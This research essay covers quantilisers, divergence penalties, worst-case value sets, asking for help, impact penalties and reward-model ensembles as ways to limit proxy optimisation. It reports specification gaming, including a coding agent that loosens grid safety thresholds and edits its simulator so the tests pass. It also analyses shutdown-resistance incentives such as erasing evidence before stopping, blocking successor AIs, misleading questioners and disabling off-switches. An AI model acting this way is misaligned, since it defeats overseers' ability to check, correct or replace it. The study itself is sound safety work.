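Suppose the proxy scores of trusted plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q of these plans then has an average score of 1 − q/2. With k = 0.01, the guarantee is as follows.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
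| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 | −0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 10 | −9.0 |

The best choice is q = √(2k), or about 0.14, which guarantees 0.86. If the proxy's average error k were only 0.0001, the AI could search ten times harder, with q at about 0.014. If k were above 0.5, even imitation would guarantee only a negative value, so the AI should do nothing if doing nothing is worth zero.

A simpler method is to draw n trusted plans and take the best-scoring one. This makes no plan more than n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw, so with n = 10 the expected hidden cost is again at most 0.1. The average proxy score is 0.91, slightly below the quantiliser's 0.95.

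Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about limited search from a different model. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The paper proves a lower bound on how much information about people's values a fixed proxy must contain for an agent that knows its environment to maximise it safely.

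The size of that bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose optimising an arbitrary goal yields a true value of about 0.01, safety requires a value of 0.5, and the agent can bring about any particular outcome in only one environment in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is small compared with ordinary training data. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they think identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes.

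Their result about limited search, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires much less. However little information the designers supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount will do better than the best uninformed behaviour, as long as some of the default policies that look equally good are actually better than others. The theorem does not specify how much optimisation that is.

### Hidden benefits

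The bound k/q assumes that designers know the average hidden cost. But they may know only how well trusted behaviour turns out overall, after hidden benefits have offset some of the costs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out the guarantees for this case.

Suppose the net hidden effect of trusted behaviour averages −0.01, and no plan has a hidden benefit above 0.05. The lower-scoring 90% of trusted plans might each have a hidden benefit of 0.05, while the top 10% each have a hidden cost of 0.55. The average is still −0.01, but a 0.1-quantiliser loses 0.55 instead of 0.1, because it drops the plans whose benefits offset the harm. Taylor raised a related worry about "butterfly effects". If ordinary actions have large long-run consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel, a quantiliser could keep most of the harm without the benefit.

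If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. If costs have a limit but benefits do not, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, never a quantiliser in between. In the example with evenly spread scores, if no plan can have a hidden cost above 0.2, taking the top-scoring plan guarantees 0.8 and imitation guarantees 0.49.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In the first, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. The second was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to prevent. In the third, the proxy rewarded a car for moving right instead of for finishing quickly. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. But the quantilisers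 clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of human games, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorems describe.

### Setting the limit from data

A quantiliser's designers need a way to set k. Jeremy Gillen proposed deriving it from a *generalisation bound*, a ceiling on how badly a learned model performs, on average, on new examples like those it was trained on.

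In his version, the AI has learned a probability distribution over the true value of each plan. Designers hold back some trusted plans whose true values they know, and check how much probability the model gave those values. Each plan gets a loss, which is high when the model was confidently wrong. After a constant is added so that no loss is negative, suppose the average loss on trusted plans is at most B. If the AI raises no plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, the average loss on the plans it chooses is at most B/q. The candidate set contains every value function that keeps the average loss within that limit, and the AI chooses the distribution over plans with the highest worst-case value across the set. A smaller q lets the AI favour better-looking plans more strongly, but also admits more candidates.

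The answer is often a quantiliser, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring plans because the model's estimates for them are too uncertain. An ordinary quantiliser doesn't do this, because its k doesn't indicate where the proxy is least reliable.

The method depends on a reasonably tight bound. Gillen cites a theoretical bound for a classifier of handwritten digits that guaranteed an error rate of at most about 16%, when the estimated true rate was 1.8%. In the example above, if k were too high by the same factor, the AI would choose q = 0.42 instead of 0.14, and its guarantee would fall from 0.86 to 0.58. The method also depends on accurate held-back values. If forged footage fooled the reviewers who assigned them, the measured loss will be too low.

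Readers of Gillen's proposal raised several objections:

- One worried that the AI would treat human values as a fact to discover and become certain it had found them. Gillen replied that the distribution over values stays fixed during deployment. The AI therefore can't become overconfident, though it also can't learn from new feedback.
- Another pointed out that the AI would still slightly favour plans whose errors make them look good. Gillen agreed, but expected the amount of exploitation to stay constant as the proxy improved and the AI searched harder.
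- Gillen himself noted that a quantiliser might build a successor that maximises. His best guess at a remedy was to penalise plans that gain much more power than expected. A commenter said that unpublished work showed some quantilisers would not do this.

Turner and Garrett Baker had asked how to choose a quantiliser's base distribution and threshold. Gillen proposed basing the distribution on imitation of people and setting the threshold by the uncertainty about values. Another objection was that almost any method of restraining an AI is the best response to *some* set of possible errors, so a proof of optimality means little unless the set resembles the errors designers expect. Gillen accepted this but argued that his set has a clear meaning and a size that designers can measure.

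### Which errors a penalty protects against

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* illustrates that objection. It is a common training method that rewards an AI for its score plus the randomness, or entropy, of its actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective equals a worst case over a particular set of disturbed rewards. For a single decision, if δ(a) is the amount by which the disturbance lowers the reward of action a, the set contains every disturbance for which

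Σₐ exp(δ(a)) ≤ a fixed budget.

With 1,000 actions and a budget of 1,000, an AI that always takes the same action can lose up to ln 1,000, or about 6.9. An AI that chooses uniformly at random loses nothing on average, because any fall in one action's reward must be balanced by rises in others. Maximising the score plus the entropy finds the best compromise, apart from a constant. Over several steps, the set of changes the opponent can make depends on the policy, so it can concentrate them on situations the AI visits often.

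Eysenbach and Levine also trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then added an obstacle. With ordinary training, the robot had learned only one route and nearly always hit the obstacle. Maximum-entropy training had taught it many routes, some of which still worked. But their guarantee against changes in the environment requires training on a more pessimistic reward than the one designers care about. The robustness also appears only when the entropy term has a fairly large weight.

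Chatbot developers use a related penalty when they train a language model against a reward model. From the reward, they subtract a multiple of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new policy S and the original policy D, which is the average of ln(S(p)/D(p)) over the outputs p that S produces. At a weight of 1, this penalty corresponds to disturbances δ for which the average of exp(δ) under D is at most 1. A plan with a probability of one in a million under D can then be overrated by at most ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, compared with 10,000 under the quantiliser's candidate set with k = 0.01.

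That difference matters for the fake with a score of 20. Suppose ordinary plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 5. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each plan's trusted probability by exp(score/weight), then rescales. At a penalty weight of 1, it picks the fake 94% of the time. At a weight of 2, it picks the fake about 0.5% of the time, but it would pick a more convincing fake that scored 40 99% of the time. The 0.1-quantiliser still picks the fake once in 100,000 choices, whatever its score.

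### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a theorem about this weakness. A distribution of scores is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy.

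For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is exp(−√t). An AI keeps its original behaviour except once in a million choices, when it picks a plan that scores above 100 million. Its average score rises by about 100, at a KL divergence of only 0.01. If it instead picks a plan above 10 billion once in 100 million choices, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.001. With a light tail such as exp(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 100.

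If true value is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence shrinks to zero ends up no better than the original, however high its proxy reward. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that relaxing the KL penalty can raise true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. According to the paper, the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of true value, since earlier experiments found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation.

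The paper looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would give a high average reward at a low divergence. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models are small and old, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

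Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different measure of departure, the *Rényi divergence* of order α:

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] ln E_S[(S/D)^(α−1)], for α > 1.

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Larger values of α penalise large increases in a plan's probability much more heavily. For the AI that picks a plan scoring above 100 million once in a million choices, the KL divergence is 0.01, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 9,970. Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed limit on the Rényi divergence limits how far the average reward can rise, for a broad family of heavy tails that includes exp(−√t). The same bound limits the average error if the error has a tail of this kind.

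Their best policy is also close to a quantiliser. It drops every plan that scores below some threshold t, multiplies the trusted probability of each remaining plan by (score − t)^(1/(α−1)), and rescales the results to sum to 1. At α = 2, the multiplier is the plan's distance above the threshold. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero and the multipliers become equal, which gives the quantiliser. In this limit, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio S(p)/D(p), which is the ratio the quantiliser caps.

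Designers who use an intermediate α need to know roughly how heavy the tail is, whereas the quantiliser's bound of k/q requires only the average hidden cost. Zhang and colleagues report that a higher α reduced reward inflation in language-model training. They produced the extreme scores themselves, by altering the rewards or attacking the reward model, because common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

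### When modest choices add up

A limit on each choice can still allow a series of choices to go far beyond it. If an AI uses q = 0.1 for six choices in a row, it can make a particular sequence a million times more likely than a trusted person would. Taylor describes an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The trusted distribution is a fair coin toss, so the AI can never make either action more than twice as likely as the coin would. But another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. The AI could write a dangerous program this way, although coin tosses would almost never produce one.

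If hidden costs add up over the choices, the problem disappears, because each choice multiplies its own expected cost by at most 1/q. Designers may not want to assume this, because in the share-trading example every trade is harmless on its own. They can instead apply the limit to whole plans, but this reduces how much the AI can gain. Suppose the AI makes two choices, each worth between 0 and 1, and trusted behaviour is spread evenly over that range. Imitating trusted behaviour gives an average total of 1. Sampling from the top eighth for each choice gives 1.88, but can raise a pair's probability by a factor of 64. Sampling from the top eighth of pairs gives 1.67 and raises no pair's probability by more than a factor of eight.

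Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, worked out a version for planning over many steps, where the situations the AI visits carry hidden costs. It limits how much more often the AI visits each situation than a trusted policy would, and an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. This version still assumes that costs add up across situations. It could detect the program only if each situation included a record of past trades, and the number of possible records doubles with every trade.

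Gillen suggested choosing a plan step by step, with each choice conditioned on the earlier ones, so that the complete plan stays within the limit. A commenter doubted that plans often divide into steps exactly enough for this to work. Gillen hoped that an approximate division would be enough, perhaps with a correction for plans sampled too often, but he had not worked this out.

### Safe enough and useful enough

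A quantiliser cannot be safer than the behaviour it starts from. If trusted people cause a disaster once in 10,000 choices and the proxy does not penalise it, a 0.001-quantiliser could cause one in every ten choices. Designers also need to estimate accurately how often rare disasters occur, but the record of trusted behaviour may be too short to contain any.

The same limit restricts what the AI can achieve. Gillen suggests that a 0.001-quantiliser of human behaviour is roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand, but warns against relying on the comparison. If only one trusted plan in a billion would cure a disease, the AI is unlikely to find the cure unless q is close to one in a billion. With k = 0.01, the bound on expected hidden cost would then be 10 million. Finding such plans by sampling would also take billions of attempts. One critic considered quantilisers a failure because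 they are roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, which is about ten bits at q = 0.001.

A commenter on Taylor's derivation suggested considering only hidden costs that a learning system could detect. Designers could train the AI against an opponent that looks for such costs, or one that bets on whether a plan came from the AI or from a trusted person. The AI could then search for plans instead of sampling repeatedly, but this gives up protection against costs the opponent can't learn to recognise.

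Developers may also be tempted to lower q when a competitor's AI does more. Gillen acknowledged that people would want to bypass the limits his method sets, but hoped that a limit calculated from evidence would be harder to change for convenience than one chosen by hand.

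## What to do when the minimum rejects every useful plan

The worst-case rule *deadlocks* when every plan except doing nothing scores below the status quo on at least one candidate value function. Deadlock becomes more likely as designers add candidates. Suppose an AI can protect a diamond by moving it to a bank, installing cameras, hiring a guard or fitting stronger locks. Doing nothing scores zero on every candidate. The designers start with one candidate, which gives most weight to security, then add four that emphasise other concerns.

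| Candidate added | Bank | Cameras | Guard | Locks | Choice so far (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | Bank (9) |
| Access | −4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Cameras (4) |
| Privacy | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | Guard (3) |
| Budget | 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | Locks (1) |
| Fire safety | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | Do nothing (0) |

The owner could rarely see a diamond kept in a bank, cameras film passers-by, a guard's wages exceed the savings on insurance, and stronger locks slow people down in a fire. Each new candidate value function rules out the plan that was winning, although every plan still beats the status quo on four of the five candidates.

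Searching more plans can postpone deadlock by finding more useful plans that pass every candidate. If each of 100 useful plans independently has a 90% chance of beating the status quo on any given candidate, about 35 of them beat it on all of ten candidates, but on average only 0.5 beat it on all of fifty. A wider search also finds more bad plans that mistakenly score well on every candidate. Once the useful plans have been rejected, one of these bad plans can win with any minimum score above zero.

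An AI that compares expected scores could also choose one of the four plans at random. With equal odds, the expected scores under the candidate value functions are 7, 1.25, 1.5, 0.25 and 0.75, all better than doing nothing. But the AI then carries out a plan that it would have rejected if it had considered that plan alone. Randomising fails if some weighted average of the candidate functions scores every plan at zero or below, as happens when the set contains a function and its reverse.

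### When doing nothing causes harm

Designers set the scale so that the status quo scores zero, even if it is terrible. Suppose patients are dying of an infection, and a treatment scores 50 on nine candidate value functions and −1 on the tenth. Under the worst-case rule, the AI withholds the treatment. The patients suffer as a result, and they probably had no say in which candidates the designers included. Designers may also notice this harm less than they should, because people can usually trace an accident to the AI that caused it, while a death that the treatment would have prevented looks like the result of ordinary illness.

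Stopping partway through a task can be worse than never starting. If the minimum rejects every useful plan after a surgical robot has opened a patient, doing nothing leaves the wound open. Designers therefore need a safe fallback for each stage, such as closing the wound and handing over to a surgeon.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" that caution alone cannot solve. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Avoiding both gives up the high reward, but trying either risks permanently low reward. The agent needs outside information, and the obvious source is a person.

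### Asking which candidate is right

In the diamond example, the most useful question to ask people is whether the budget candidate is wrong. If they say it is, the guard plan's minimum score rises to 2. Discarding the access, privacy or fire-safety candidate would make a rejected plan acceptable with a minimum of only 1, and discarding the security candidate would make none acceptable.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study an agent that may change only what its user has permitted and that chooses its questions by minimax regret. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they consider an agent that knows of no safe plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. For example, if six plans need cameras and the other four block a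 corridor, the agent can rule out all ten once the user refuses both side effects.

People may struggle to judge a value function written as a list of weights, so an AI can show them plans instead. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a method that shows people the best plan for each of two candidate value functions. It picks the pair with the largest total loss from mistaking each candidate for the other, weighted by how probable the two candidates are. For f and g in the earlier example about scales, the two possible mistakes would lose 3 and 4 points, or 7 in total before weighting.

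*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks about whatever its human teacher neglected during a demonstration. A person showing the robot how to carry a coffee cup may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to the robot's distance from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance from people, and assumes that features unrelated to the task have almost no weight. It then asks the person to compare two movements and explains which feature to attend to. In simulation, the corrected starting beliefs did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together.

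The assumption about unrelated features is the risky part for a worst-case planner. The robot relies on a language model to judge which features are irrelevant, and a wrong judgement could remove the only candidate value function that gives a bad plan a low score.

### Asking while planning cautiously

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* combines questions with cautious planning. A robot moves around a 12-by-12 grid whose cells have several features, and it has to learn how much each feature is worth. It collects the grids it encounters into batches. For each batch, it asks about the set of five reward functions that should reduce its uncertainty the most. The answerer says which of the five works best on each grid, and the robot updates its probabilities after every answer and carries them over to the next batch.

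The older active method, which uses questions about only one grid, came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully recovered the true function. The batch method recovered it after 30 answers with four batches of five grids, and after 10 answers with batches of ten. When each new batch introduced features new to the robot, the batch method needed about 40 answers. Different grids reveal different consequences of the same reward function, which probably explains the improvement.

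While the robot was still learning, the study tested two kinds of cautious planner. One took the worst reward for each cell across 10 or 100 sampled functions, and the other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Of these, subtracting one times the variance worked best. In the example routes, the robot stayed near its starting cell when it used 100 samples or subtracted 100 times the variance. The study calls this *blindness to success*. Like the lava robot, which avoided good surprises as well as bad ones, these planners gave up a lot of reward. But the loss disappeared once the answers had determined the reward function, at about the same time as an ordinary planner became optimal.

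The answers came from a program that knew the true reward function, so the study doesn't show that people could answer as well. Each question also needs a separate answer for every grid in the batch. When the robot got only one answer for a whole batch, it never settled on one reward function.

### Whether the AI will ask, and for how long

A strict worst-case planner may never ask a question, even a useful one. Suppose one question would reveal which candidate in the table is right, and the AI would then carry out the best plan for that candidate. The best plans for the five candidates score 9, 4, 3, 2 and 2, so asking has a minimum score of 2, minus a small penalty for the question. Now add a sixth candidate that scores every plan below zero. If it is right, the AI asks the question and then does nothing, which is slightly worse than doing nothing from the start because of the penalty.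 The planner therefore chooses not to ask. Designers can prevent this by treating the question as part of the status quo, or by using a separate rule to decide when the AI asks.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which a system defers to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. If inaction would lose 5 points on average, the expert's choice would lose 1, and the penalty is 2, the system should ask. This calculation requires probabilities, which the worst-case rule was meant to avoid, but only to decide whether to ask. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can search for a missing requirement itself or ask a busy human. In one example, it asks immediately if the fee for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60.

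Whether the AI asks the person also depends on how much it trusts them. In the games that *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) analyses, an agent with any uncertainty about the payoffs will ask a fully rational human. The less rational the agent believes the human to be, the more uncertain it must be before it asks.

Designers would like the questions to become rare eventually. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this isn't safe in general. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They get a better result by assuming that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations, and that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent then asks only in unfamiliar situations.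 Its rate of asking and the gap between its total risk of catastrophe and the mentor's both approach zero over time.

The later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that also seek high reward, but the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. Leaving out constants, the bound on the average shortfall falls to about 3% of its initial value after a million steps if one number describes each situation, but only to about 53% if ten numbers do. The agent learns to do about as well as its mentor, so a mentor who approves forgeries would pass that mistake on.

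A wrong answer can permanently remove the true value function from the candidate set. If each answer eliminates half the candidates, ten answers reduce 1,024 candidates to one. But if people answer wrongly 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of those answers removes the true function. Asking each question three times and taking the majority reduces that chance to about 7%, provided the errors are independent. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) studies how to narrow a set of reward functions when some answers are wrong.

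### When questions stop helping

Asking more questions doesn't help if the remaining candidates all predict the same answer to each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls such reward functions partially identifiable. For example, Merker and colleagues' robot asks a person to compare two movements by looking only at its distance from people. If both movements keep the same distance, the answer contains no information.

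Even unlimited comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined, as with chatbot reward models, and they may not reveal the reward function behind those scores (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows why the constant can matter. Suppose function A gives a robot −1 for every step and 10 for the step that finishes the task. Function B adds 2 to each reward, making them 1 and 12. Switching from A to B raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so both functions predict the same answers when people compare the clips. Yet the robot should finish quickly under A and delay as long as possible under B.

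A different kind of question would distinguish these two functions, since A scores a quick finish higher than a slow one and B scores it lower. Sometimes no such question is available. The same paper proves that in some environments, even error-free preferences of the kind it studies don't contain enough information to identify the best policies.

Ambiguity is harmless if it doesn't affect the task. Two functions that differ only in how they score snow will give every plan in a desert the same score. If the ambiguity does affect the task and the worst-case loss is too large, Lazzati and Metelli conclude that designers have to collect more feedback or, if none is available, accept a weaker guarantee.

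### Accepting a loss

The simplest weaker guarantee is a tolerance. Designers could permit any plan that scores at least −1 on every candidate, then choose the permitted plan with the highest average. In the diamond example, this permits cameras and locks, and the AI picks cameras, which average 2.6 against 1.8 for locks. The AI may lose a point on privacy, and a hundred similar decisions could lose a hundred, so designers would also need to limit the total loss. The tolerance also protects less against deception, because a forgery that scores −0.5 on the diamond's location could be chosen for its high scores on other candidates.

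Minimax regret treats forgone benefits as losses, including those forgone by doing nothing. In the table, doing nothing scores as much as 9 points below the best plan, on security. Cameras score at most 4 points below the best plan, on privacy. That is the smallest maximum shortfall of any plan, so the AI installs cameras. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) states that no other policy can beat the chosen policy by more than the chosen policy's maximum regret, whichever feasible reward function is right.

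Minimax regret can break the deadlock, but it can also give up the protection that made the worst-case rule attractive. The earlier forgery scores 100 on video and sensors, and honest guarding falls 94 points short of it on video. The forgery's largest shortfall is only 9 points, on location, so minimax regret selects the forgery.

If the set contains a function and its reverse, every policy has a large worst-case loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures regret as a proportion of the value at stake, so the units and zero point don't matter. A policy that loses 20% under one function loses 80% under its reverse, so no policy can have a worst-case loss below 50%. The paper also shows that worst-case regret often can't be reduced meaningfully, even if people can tell the robot the true function later.

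Designers can also break deadlock with Taylor's combined objective, the minimum plus a small multiple ε of a main goal u:

ε·E[u(p)] + minᵢ E[uᵢ(p)].

If security is the main goal and ε is 0.1, cameras score 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the AI still does nothing. If ε is 0.2, cameras score 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and every other plan scores below zero, so the AI installs the cameras. Taylor limits expected losses to ε times the expected gain on u. This limit is only useful if u has a ceiling. With ε at 0.2, it would allow a forgery that scored a million on u to cause a loss of 200,000 on another candidate.

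### Incentives to resist correction

Taylor wanted this AI to become more cautious when someone presses a shutdown button. This can work if the AI treats the press as evidence that u is wrong, but designers have to specify that connection, and the AI's starting information must leave open whether u is wrong.

Even then, Taylor warned, the AI may try to repair the scores it has lowered before it stops. Suppose it has installed the cameras, lowering the privacy score to −1, and the operators press the button. If the AI now disregards u, leaving the cameras in place has a minimum of −1, while removing them and erasing the recordings returns the minimum to 0. The AI therefore has a reason to do this before it shuts down, perhaps while the operators are trying to preserve the recordings as evidence. A smaller ε limits the expected losses that need repairing, but Taylor doubted that designers would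 trust the AI's calculations more than they would trust it simply to shut down.

Two later proposals deal with correction more directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives in strict order: deference to people, preserving people's access to the off-switch, truthfulness, limited side effects and the task. No gain on a lower objective can justify ignoring a stop command, so repairs would have to wait. The proofs assume that engineers can measure each objective accurately, which is harder for agents that use tools and work for hours. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead gives a method for converting a goal into a version under which the agent accepts updates and interruptions.

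A mistaken candidate creates a different incentive, even if the AI has no main goal. Suppose the AI predicts that people will discover the mistake and build a new AI that leaves the candidate out. That outcome would score lower by the mistaken candidate's standard, so the current AI might have a reason to prevent the new one from being built, or to make its designers include the mistake.

Taylor replied that the zero point largely removes this incentive to block new AIs. The expected status quo already includes people building later AIs, so every candidate function scores that future as zero. Suppose blocking a new AI would score 10 on the mistaken candidate and −50 on the function the new AI would use. If both functions are in the set, the minimum score for blocking is −50, which is worse than the status quo, so the AI doesn't block the new one.

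The exception is a later AI whose value function is missing from the set. If every value function in the set scores blocking that AI at 1 or more, the current AI prefers to block it. This is a serious gap, because people most need a replacement when the original set omitted something important.

Asking people questions can create a similar incentive. If an AI drops candidate value functions after each answer and scores plans only on the rest, it gains by asking questions in a way that gets the strictest candidates removed. Designers can reduce this incentive by having the AI score its whole policy, including the questions, on the original candidates. Misleading people into discarding a candidate then lowers the policy's score on that candidate.

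### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) limits side effects without requiring every candidate to approve a plan. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary function, the agent estimates how much reward it could still collect if it switched to pursuing that function. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes these amounts compared with doing nothing for a step:

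R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, Qᵢ is the reward attainable on auxiliary function i, and λ scales the penalty. Suppose the agent could attain 10 on each of three auxiliary functions after doing nothing, and 9, 10 and 13 after acting. The absolute changes add up to 4, and the rewards attainable after doing nothing add up to 30, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 4/30, or about 0.09. A single auxiliary function can raise the penalty but usually cannot rule out the action.

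Turner and colleagues' main finding was that the auxiliary functions don't have to resemble human values. In small grid worlds, agents with randomly generated auxiliary functions avoided damage that nobody had told them to avoid. In a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out, five random functions were enough to prevent this. Their explanation is that breaking things or getting stuck interferes with many goals at once, probably including the correct one. This is a much weaker requirement than including the true function in a candidate set.

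The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps more options than it would otherwise have had. In a world with an off-switch, a version that penalised only decreases disabled the switch. The full version, which also looked several steps ahead, left the switch alone and gave up its goal. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch, since it would still have had time to do so after waiting a single step.

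An agent that compares the world with how it would be had the agent never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this. The full version passed all five of the study's tests, although it planned with a perfect model of each tiny world.

AUP can deadlock too. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal ends the run and reduces every auxiliary amount to zero. The net reward for success is therefore 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents and adjusts the size of the penalty during use, because too small a penalty allows harm and too large a penalty stops the agent from acting.

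## Testing the rule on language models

Researchers have tested the worst-case rule on language models. They train several reward models and use the lowest score to train a language model or choose among its responses. They then judge the results with a stronger scorer, called the *gold* reward model, which stands in for the true value function and takes no part in the optimisation. If the lowest score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the language model is *overoptimising*, which means it is getting worse at the task as it gets better at exploiting the reward models' errors.

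Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced this kind of test in 2023, using one reward model at a time. The gold score rose at first and then often fell, and larger reward models and more training data did not eliminate the problem.

The tests apply search pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward models pick one. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, which can take it much further from its original behaviour.

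### Five reward models that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a gold model with 7 billion. The language model wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained five reward models on these labels, using the same settings but different random seeds, which determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, they also made 25% of the labels wrong, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

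In best-of-n sampling, choosing by the minimum score showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, with clean or noisy labels. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean worked equally well. Choosing by the mean alone led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. To eliminate it, Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, and the final gold score was noticeably lower. With the smaller penalty, the ensembles stayed stable even when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

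The paper's abstract puts the gain in best-of-n sampling at up to 70%, while its results section puts it at about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The results section's figures are better to use because they are more specific. They compare the final gold score with the average for single reward models of 44 million parameters. The paper reports gains of up to this size for all three ways of combining scores, including the mean.

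A percentage change in a reward score means little, because the score's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.8 to 1.4 is a gain of 75%, but if the gold model added 1 to every score, the gain would be 33%.

Win rates avoid this problem, and they make the gain look smaller. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the gold model scored the minimum's choice above a single reward model's choice on 58.3% of prompts. The mean's choice won on 57.8%, so the minimum had almost no advantage over the mean. The minimum did better in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, which had 7 million parameters. It won 57.9% of comparisons with single models, while the mean won 50.8%, though both figures varied by three or four points depending on the single model.

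The reward models' disagreements suggest why a cautious rule helped in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean score, but only about 20% when training penalised variance. Maximising the mean apparently rewarded the language model for finding responses that some of the five overrated.

This was a fairly easy test of the rule. The gold model that scored the results had also generated the training labels, so the labels contained random mistakes but none of the systematic ones that human raters make.

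The gold score also doesn't measure many aspects of an answer. One prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. A language model trained on a single reward model gave a long answer that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Training on the minimum produced a shorter, more readable answer that gave the distance to the airport as about 43 miles. The best-of-n answer chosen by the minimum gave it as 10.7 miles.

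### Diversity from pretraining

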